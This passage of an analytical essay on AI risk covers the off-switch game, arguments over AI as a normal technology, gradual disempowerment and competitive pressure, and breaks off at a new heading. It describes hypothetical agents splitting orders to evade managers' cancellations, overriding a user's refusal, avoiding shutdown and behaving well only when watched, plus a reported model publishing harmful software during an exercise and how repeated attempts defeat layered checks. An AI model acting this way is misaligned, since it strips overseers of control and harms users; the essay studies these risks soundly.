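Misinterpreting a system can also make it harder to control. If everyone in the shop believes that the agent only keeps records, nobody will check its orders, and head office may first hear of a problem from the bank. Suchman's interest in overlooked work is useful here, because the person who enters the deliveries may be the first to notice that too much milk is arriving.

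### Resistance that a planner can foresee

In November 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after public protests. The opponents had to persuade the supervisors, as opponents of nuclear power in Austria had to persuade voters, but the robots did not resist the change.

A goal-directed system can take part in a dispute like this if it can predict what people will do. The purchasing agent might learn that managers often cancel orders above £5,000, and that cancelled orders lead to empty shelves. It could then split an order for £12,000 into three of £4,000. It would not need to dislike the managers, since it would be predicting their behaviour just as it predicts the customers'. When people threw stones at cyclists in the 1880s, only the rider, not the bicycle, could choose another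 road to avoid them.

The agent could also use its foresight to ask the managers first. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to do this. It responds to Alan Turing's suggestion, in a 1951 radio talk, that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", which works only if the machine leaves the switch alone.

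In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (probability 0.6) | If the action is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
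|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the action and waits | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting is the best choice because the human stops the robot only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm. The human's decision gives the robot information, and decision theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

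A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, because it expects a payoff of 1 from acting immediately and at most 1 from waiting. If it thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the human will switch it off by mistake, it does better to act immediately.

The theorem covers only machines trying to serve the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the human's decision had no connection with the action's value, the robot would have no more reason to allow it than a lightning strike. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips is in this position. If someone tries to switch it off, it learns that a person disapproves of its plan but gets no evidence about how many paperclips the plan would make. Uncertainty about human preferences gives such a machine no reason to wait, so the game offers no protection against some of the most dangerous kinds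 of misalignment.

### When the human can be wrong

People also make mistakes. If the human in the example decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting is worth 0.6 − ε, and the robot still prefers to wait as long as ε is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − ε, so it stops deferring once the human's error rate reaches 5 per cent. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act defers only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong.

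Sometimes we would want a machine that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and nobody would want the toddler to be able to turn it off. This reasoning is less comforting if a very capable machine comes to see adults as we see toddlers.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a very low error rate in a person's answers can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to them. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always matches her preference, asking first is worth 40.5, since she approves nine times in ten and the booking is then worth 45 on average. This advantage disappears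 if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, which could happen because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself.

Rob could also ask Alice and then ignore her answer, so a system that wants information from people will not necessarily let them decide. If her answers were wrong 2 per cent of the time, Rob would maximise expected value by booking the hotel even after she had said no. There would still be about a 16 per cent chance that she wanted it, and she would gain far more from a hotel she liked than she would lose from one she didn't.

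Neth also questions whether such agents would always want the information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. A realistic agent can't be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, since the exact calculation is often too hard for any computer and the agent's own mechanisms can fail.

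The game was meant to save designers from having to state exactly what people want. Neth replies that they would instead have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. If those beliefs are strange and the robot holds them confidently, it may go ahead with something irreversible. Neth's example, taken from Stuart Russell, is a scheme to stop climate change that also turns the sky orange permanently.

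More recent work on the game has found further limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human reasons imperfectly, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but may not be sufficient. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI may avoid shutdown even when helping a perfectly rational human, if the two have different information. For example, a robot that has read the latest safety report may expect a person who has seen only the old one to stop it for a sensible but outdated reason.

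Designers can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

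All of these results are about idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of present AI systems obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. We can't learn from the game whether a current language model will let someone stop it, and experiments with real models are better evidence about that.

### When people can still withdraw

Resistance can still work against a goal-directed system if the system has learned to value giving way, or if it gives people's judgement more weight than its own. It can also work if the system cannot predict the attempt to stop it, or cannot do anything about it. For example, if the grocery chain's agent can only place orders, it cannot prevent an electrician from cutting its power. This is a good reason to limit what an agent can reach, although the limits also make it less useful.

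People can also refuse a system before anyone switches it on, while it cannot yet resist. This timing matters more than it did with earlier technologies. Collingridge argued that by the time people know a technology's effects, it has become expensive to change. Austrians could still refuse a nuclear power station after they had paid for it, because the building could not stop them. An agent with an open-ended goal and enough access could copy itself elsewhere before people knew its effects, and they might then be unable to withdraw however much they spent.

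## Which of the objections still count against arguments for AI risk?

If people can refuse an AI system before it is switched on, they can also build a different one or use it more cautiously. Three objections to the older theories concern such choices. They say that the design could have been different, that a technology's effects depend on adoption and institutions, and that talk of inevitability serves those who profit from it. None of these objections assumes that the machine is passive, so showing that an AI system has goals is not enough to refute them.

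An objection counts against Carlsmith's argument only if it makes at least one of his six premises less likely. The objections about will, ownership, users and resistance mostly concern the fourth premise, that some misaligned systems will seek power. The table shows where the other three objections apply.

| Objection | Premise it touches | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The design could have gone otherwise | Third | Whether aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive |
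| Effects depend on adoption and institutions | Mainly the fifth, partly the third and fourth | Whether the problem would grow until humanity as a whole lost power |
| Talk of inevitability serves interests | First and second, indirectly | How far to trust claims about what companies can and will build |

If someone gives every premise a probability of 80 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of about 26 per cent. An objection that lowers the fifth premise to 20 per cent reduces the conclusion to just under 7 per cent. An objection can therefore greatly weaken the argument and still leave a risk that most governments would want to reduce.

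### Who decides which goals are common

Pinch and Bijker argued that the bicycle could have ended up with a different shape. People who argue that AI is risky usually reply that the choice of design makes little difference for AI, because agents with very different designs and goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off.

That answer depends on how common different goals are. Companies make some goals far more common than others by choosing which texts a model learns from, which behaviour earns reward and which products to sell.

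The same choices influence what happens when training goes wrong. In the example with four outcomes, 7.5 per cent of agents resisted shutdown when training failed in one case out of ten and each failure produced a random ranking. Suppose a company trains its model on so many examples of stopping when asked that shutdown still ranks first in nine failures out of ten, and only the tenth produces a random ranking. Then 0.75 per cent of agents resist. If another company rewards only finished tasks, so that the agent prefers to carry on whenever training fails, 10 per cent resist. Training fails equally often in all three cases, and we cannot find out which is closest to reality by counting the possible goals.

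Real models also differ a lot, as they did in the office tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed. Anthropic's experiment with flawed exercises showed that a change in training can be enough to cause such differences.

Some training methods are riskier than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor single out reinforcement learning used to maximise one score over a long period. In a well-known example, a boat-racing program learned to circle indefinitely and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

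Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that researchers put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into systems that help teams of people work better. Changing that balance could affect safety as well as jobs. An AI legal assistant that drafts one letter and hands it back has little left to achieve if someone interrupts it, so it has less reason to keep going than an agent given two years to win a case.

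The objection therefore bears directly on Carlsmith's third premise, but that premise is a comparison, so a safer design counts against it only if companies can build it without much more trouble and customers want the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, doubts that customers will want it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote MIRI's view that "goal-oriented behavior is economically useful" and that the leading companies are deliberately trying to produce it.

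Nobody found out how well record-playback would have worked if General Electric had kept it, which should make both sides cautious. Critics who say AI could be different similarly need to show a safer system doing useful work. If such a system exists and companies pass it over, the danger comes from their choice, not from the technical difficulty of alignment. A government could then do more by changing which systems companies have reason to sell than by funding alignment research.

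Changing course may also get harder because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last ten years. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble becoming established in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a reason to expect slower progress, but it is equally a reason to doubt that companies will soon switch to a safer design, and it fits Hughes's account of how technologies begin to gain momentum.

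### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on what happens after companies build an AI system. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, so they don't mean that it is unimportant. They reject technological determinism and expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages in the spread of a technology. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and organisations, habits and laws change as use spreads. Rapid progress in the first stage does little to speed up the last. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. They gained much more once they had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how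 they hired and trained workers.

Concern about safety slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex software can fail in ways its makers do not notice. The American company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had partly been copying the doctor's diagnosis. Even where mistakes matter less, people used AI sparingly at first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

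Narayanan and Kapoor start their case for human control by distinguishing a system's capability from its power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. Writers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they concentrate on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power, largely with methods from ordinary engineering. A company can give a program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, watch for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers that halt it at a preset limit. They don't think a person should have to approve every step, because that person would soon start approving steps without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful one.

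If this works, Carlsmith's fifth premise is doubtful, since a misaligned system with little access and many people watching it could not disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against the third premise. They imagine asking a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order so literally that it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with anything important. Badly misaligned systems would therefore not look attractive to deploy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might deceive its testers, but they consider this an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve.

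"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more measurements all but ruled out an impact. But astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while they were uncertain about it. The comparison therefore supports doing more research on misalignment, but does not justify acting as if the risk were already zero.

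### Fast adopters and clever machines

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The paper objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, although the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. For example, a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone, even at a hospital that may spend years choosing a sepsis tool. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

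Narayanan and Kapoor give a very different impression of doctors' use of AI in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The gap between 76 and 12 per cent is too wide for either figure to be a safe basis for forecasting.

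How doctors use AI may not matter much for human disempowerment. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive users to be governments, armed forces and, above all, AI laboratories. A laboratory doesn't need a hospital committee's approval, has few regulations to satisfy and can use a new model for research immediately. If that research quickly produced far more capable models, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

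Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it. That distinction is hard to maintain after Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that reached outside systems during an exercise, with no customer involved. An agent with an internet connection can affect strangers even if its makers think they are only testing it. But simple access controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have prevented much of the trouble if someone had configured them properly.

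The AI Futures Project accepts such controls as a way to gain time, but expects them to fail against systems far more capable than people. It draws an analogy with computer security, where a good password keeps out most criminals, but an agency defending itself against a foreign intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. Staff loyalty is the equivalent of alignment.

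This disagreement depends partly on how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose a harmful action has to pass three independent checks, each of which misses one such action in ten. A single attempt succeeds one time in a thousand. An agent that can make a thousand attempts without consequences has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If somebody stops the agent after the first failure, the chance stays at one in a thousand. So several imperfect safeguards can be very effective if people act on failed attempts, unless the agent can work out beforehand which attempt will pass. A much more capable agent would be better at working this out, and the checks would no longer fail independently.

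Early tests have a similar weakness. They would catch a robot that steals paperclips, but not one that behaves well because it knows people are watching. Models already sometimes recognise tests, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the experiment about the AI laboratory, and Anthropic says its own tests gave no warning about Mythos 5. Both cases make it less likely that testing alone would keep every misaligned system away from important work, though neither shows a model deceiving its testers as part of a long plan.

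### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Twenty months is long enough to see which parts of the case look stronger, though too short to test a forecast about decades. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated it most. AI researchers did better but still expected too little.

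This counts against the limits on technical progress that Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, but it doesn't refute their main argument that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities improved quickly. Their position on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, has also changed. In the guide of September 2025, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it and that their framework would hold even if it happened, though they conceded in a footnote that it would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example.

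That exception is large, because the AI Futures Project's whole argument is about such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now say they take the possibility seriously and want to measure progress towards it. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers AI agents produced, and conclude that agents cannot yet do open-ended research. That result may not hold for long, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI.

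Their expectations about adoption have held up better, though much of the evidence is impressionistic. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in an entirely normal way. There are some figures for radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect (2025), the Mayo Clinic in the United States has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

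Slow effects at first do not show that later effects will be slow too. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and argues that gradual impact does not imply continuity with past technologies. The example of the radiologists is also better evidence about employment than about control. A hospital could keep all its staff and still depend on software that none of them could overrule in practice.

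Narayanan now expects very wide automation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a talk in which he would take seriously the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive work, although over decades. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the tasks that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next, because they will be unwilling to leave unknown dangers to AI. Human control would then depend on people continuing to keep those tasks.

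One of Narayanan and Kapoor's original predictions is especially important for control: that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should stop at the human level, since exceptional people already persuade far better than average ones. If AI does become much more persuasive, a system could talk its operators into giving it access, so limits on access would protect them less. Todd's comparison doesn't settle this, because he was scoring general progress.

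Kapoor and colleagues describe the fear of superintelligence as technological determinism, because it assumes that a powerful enough AI would override every institution in its way. They note that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption. The charge is fair when someone just assumes that institutions will give way. But Bostrom offers a mechanism that Ellul did not, in which an agent could treat a regulation or budget limit as an obstacle and plan around it. The agent would still need money, computing power and people willing to do what it asked, or some way of taking these by force. When the AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligence could speed things up by influencing officials, it still has to explain why the officials would allow this.

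### Who gains from calling AI unstoppable

Noble and Wyatt complained that talk of technical necessity helps employers hide their own decisions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related complaint about academic papers on existential risk from AI. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 entries, which they reduced to 81 papers by removing duplicates and screening first the titles and abstracts, then the texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared set of questions about how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and which social and material conditions it discussed.

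Many of the papers presented AI as a rival to humans, and many linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common. One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look precise and give their authors undeserved authority. Almost none of the papers considered the investment, chips, data, laws and politics on which AI depends. Bareis and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat most of these futures as "wishful worries" and pay more attention to present harms. They add that powerful companies promote stories about superhuman AI to increase their own value.

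The criticism of talk about consciousness does not apply to instrumental convergence, which requires a machine to plan but not to be conscious. The criticism that social conditions are neglected is more damaging, because Carlsmith's second and fifth premises are about what people and institutions will do. It is unclear how typical the 81 papers are, because the search left out books, blogs and reports such as Carlsmith's, where much of the debate has taken place. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical researchers seem to publish elsewhere, so the lack of social science may partly reflect the choice of databases. They also describe most of the patterns with words such as "many" and "few" rather than counts. The search also predates most of the experiments and incidents that now provide evidence about how AI agents behave.

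Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three groups that disagree about AI, and found determinism in all three. MIRI warns of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments do not interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms, wants technology to serve marginalised communities and defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, MIRI considers catastrophe almost certain without a halt, Andreessen sees free markets as the only route to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

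One text cannot represent a whole group, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they offer only a snapshot. They also use "determinism" so loosely that it covers any warning that something bad will happen unless someone acts. MIRI is gloomy in its text, but it asks governments for an "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if they could not use one. The Future of Life Institute likewise assumed that companies had a choice when it called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023. People who ask for a halt may be too pessimistic about what will happen otherwise, but they are not arguing that technology is autonomous.

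Neither a speaker's motive nor an idea's origin settles whether an argument is sound. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot would be no worse if he had a financial interest in its conclusion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace current debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, but a danger can be real even if novelists described it first.

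Motives matter more when a speaker asks to be trusted. Anyone with the training can check Gallow's proofs, but outsiders cannot check a chief executive's private reasons for predicting superhuman AI in two years, so it is sensible to ask what the company gains from the prediction. Even so, Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, whereas superforecasters had badly underestimated progress. Someone who ignored the leaders because of their financial interest would have made worse forecasts over those 18 months.

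The objection applies more strongly to how people defend Carlsmith's second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agents. Moore's Law came true partly because chipmakers planned around it. If every AI company believes a rival will build a dangerous system anyway, each has a stronger reason to build it first. People who repeat that nobody can stop AI may therefore strengthen the incentive they describe.

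### Who builds, who deploys and who can stop

To answer these objections, anyone who argues that AI is a risk has to explain what particular people will do, as well as what goals a machine would have. Suppose a retail company tells an agent to make as much profit as possible over the coming year. Someone defending the third premise should explain who trained the agent, what they rewarded, how often such training has produced agents that won't stop when asked, and why the developer didn't sell the company something safer.

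The fourth and fifth premises depend on who gave the agent access to money and computers, and on why their checks would miss its first attempts to get more. Losing control of one agent in one company also does not by itself amount to the disempowerment of humanity. The argument needs a reason why the failure would spread, for example that thousands of companies run copies of the same model, or that the agent can use the first company's resources to break into others.

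Finally, anyone making the argument has to explain who could stop the agent and why they would fail. The retailer could close its account, the developer could withdraw the model, and a court or regulator might order either of them to act. They would have to notice the problem in time and accept the losses from stopping the agent. They might not notice because the agent hid what it was doing. Or everyone might see the danger but keep the agent running because a competitor would take their customers if they stopped.

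## Can competition put technology out of control even if AI systems have no goals of their own?

A company that keeps a dangerous agent running because it fears its competitors has lost some of its freedom, even if the agent never disobeys. Ellul and Winner thought whole societies were in a similar position, but competition played only a small part in their explanations. In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made competition central to his explanation. He argued that a group can reject a powerful technology, but groups that adopt it will eventually outcompete those that don't.

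### Free to refuse, for a while

Dafoe calls this theory *military-economic adaptationism*. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited the saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that military and economic competition "forces us through". He describes several levels of selection. Two people in a workshop can build whatever they like, but for their invention to spread, they need money and must not provoke too much opposition, so they have to compete for resources. A society that does well economically may still lose a war to its neighbour, and one that wins its wars may ruin the land it lives on.

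Suppose ten towns out of a hundred adopt a machine that raises their growth from 1 to 3 per cent a year, and the other ninety refuse it for good. All the towns start equally rich. After ten years, the adopters own about 12 per cent of the total wealth, and towns appear free to choose. After 112 years the adopters own half, and after 200 years about 85 per cent, although no town has changed its mind. The refusers have also grown richer, so they have a problem only if the adopters use their wealth against them, for example by buying their land or raising an army.

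Dafoe thinks this difference of scale explains much of the disagreement between Ellul's generation and its critics. Scholars who study individual decisions usually find that people shaped the technology, while those who study centuries find large patterns that nobody seems to have chosen, and both can be right. He imagines scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing rocks into the water. A colleague who has travelled the world tells them that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. They would be wrong to dismiss this because they had never seen the Moon move water, though they could fairly ask how it does so. For the large patterns in technology, Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism. Wars are common over centuries but rare in the few years that a case study covers, so a historian of one machine may never see competition's effect.

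The theory is hard to test because people often adopt a technology when they expect to lose without it, just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for crashes. Dafoe admits that a critic could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. He therefore looked for a society that had made its own choices about technology until outsiders stopped it.

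### Japan after 1853

He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. In his account, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese forgot how. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return for an answer. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

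Dafoe simplifies the history. Japanese lords kept stocks of matchlock guns throughout the period, and farmers used them to drive off animals, so the country had fallen behind but had not forgotten firearms. The historian Henry Smith, in *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan*, calls the familiar story of an isolated, despotic country opened by Perry a "mythology". But the part most important to Dafoe's argument is well supported. Atsumi and Bernhofen (2011), in *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes*, conclude that the treaties after Perry's arrival triggered the changes that let Japan catch up with the Western powers by the eve of the First World War.

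Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island, protected by the sea until steamships made the crossing easy. A society's freedom to refuse a technology would then depend on how well its rivals can exploit that refusal, which varies a lot. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology faster when competition among states is stronger, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. Dafoe himself says military competition has declined greatly in the modern era.

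Dafoe also extends Hughes's comparison of Chicago and London. Britain kept its local electricity suppliers, which suited its politics, until they became too expensive, and then built a national grid. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already set up a board in 1926 to build the grid. The earlier date suggests that cost mattered more than any immediate threat. The British case also shows how much the theory leaves open, since Britain gave up small local networks without copying Chicago's private monopoly.

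Dafoe applies the same reasoning to attempts to make AI safer. He thinks people who want to change history should avoid places where the system will cancel out their efforts. For example, researchers worried about safety helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers. But customers want assistants that do as they are told, so companies might have developed the same method about two years later anyway. On this view, the best safety work is work that companies would not otherwise do in time, which Dafoe compares to inventing the seatbelt before the car. One example is learning to detect a model that hides its misalignment.

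He considers coordination between countries even more important. Countries that cooperated could use AI only where it was safe, even if engineers had solved just 90 per cent of the alignment problem. Without cooperation, obedient systems could fight their owners' wars even if engineers had solved the whole problem.

### When nobody needs people any more

In Dafoe's history, the winners still need people to work, pay taxes and fight. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all this better and more cheaply. They think people influence large institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and simply because institutions can't function without them. They consider the second kind of influence easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

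About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the economy. Companies supply coffee because people who earn wages want to buy it. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would earn less, and companies would have more reason to serve whoever had the money instead. A company that insisted on human oversight might lose business to one that let its AI systems decide. Companies would also stop training people for work they expected to automate, which would leave fewer people able to do it and make automation harder to avoid.

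States have educated citizens and extended their rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil. Such a state can pay off the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police might not.

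The argument about culture is more speculative. An idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful ideas can become. Machines that write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now imitate the character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it isn't evidence that a culture can spread without people.

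Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another could reduce people's influence over the second. This is their main answer to the objection that people would notice the trend and stop it. For instance, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, it would have more power over its citizens, because they would depend on it for their living and contribute little that it needed. Companies that profit from automation would also spend some of their money on influencing the government.

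In this account, no AI system has to resist shutdown or want power, and every one could do exactly what its user asked. The account is therefore much closer to Ellul and Winner than to Bostrom. Managers replace people because they calculate that it is worthwhile, as Ellul expected, and large organisations influence the politicians who should control them, as Winner described. But Ellul and Winner were writing about people who had learned to want what the system supplied and who could still change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who have done so but can no longer stop anything by striking. This would be full disempowerment, which Heystee's version of Ellul did not establish.

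Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from people being economically useless to their being powerless. Most pensioners no longer work, yet democratic governments spend enormous sums on them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy after fifty years of living partly on oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working people still pay for the pensions and staff the Norwegian police. Neither example shows what would happen if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, but both suggest that people who lost their economic usefulness would not quickly lose their political rights.

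### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, job losses weaken unions, which leads to more job losses, but they never lead to a protest that changes the law. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism, in which society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI.

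Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people who live off the AI industry and people it has displaced. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so a single worldwide decline seems unlikely. Even before anyone builds very powerful AI, fear of it might cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, revolution and regulation, and give reasons why each might fail. They argue, for instance, that a state with automated surveillance could stop unrest before it grew. But they don't say how bad things would have to get before people resisted, or whether people would resist in time for it to work. Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on this. A strike puts much less pressure on a company once it no longer needs its workers, so people who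 saw the change coming could do far more than people who waited for it.

The examples of resistance are not very encouraging, though. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between countries may not protect anyone either. In Dafoe's theory, competition acts on those differences, because a country can keep its restrictions on AI only if its rivals gain little from having none. Political conflict could also speed up adoption if each side turned to AI to defeat the other.

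### The airliner Congress refused to pay for

The American supersonic airliner shows that people can hold back a technology that works. President Kennedy announced the programme in 1963, largely to keep Britain and France from having the market to themselves with Concorde. By the time Congress voted to end its funding in March 1971, both Concorde and a Soviet rival had flown. The airliner's supporters argued that America would fall behind, much as people now argue about AI, but they lost the Senate vote 51 to 46.

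Their opponents had several advantages. The government was paying most of the development costs because Boeing would not risk the money, so one vote was enough to end the project. People also knew about one of the main harms in advance. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to the noise, and thousands complained. The tests helped avoid Collingridge's problem, in which the effects of a technology become clear only after it is expensive to change.

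Refusing also turned out to be only a slight disadvantage. Only 14 Concordes ever carried airline passengers, and the Soviet aircraft did so for less than a year. Boeing went on selling slower and cheaper jets all over the world. The case therefore refutes the view that people must build whatever they can, but not Dafoe's theory, which applies to technologies that give their users an advantage.

Missile defence is a harder test because it had obvious military value. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two defensive sites each, and each could check by satellite that the other was complying. Each government expected that if it built more defences, the other would build more missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. So even hostile rivals can hold back a useful weapon if they both expect to lose from a race and can see what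 the other is doing.

### The attempt to slow AI in 2026

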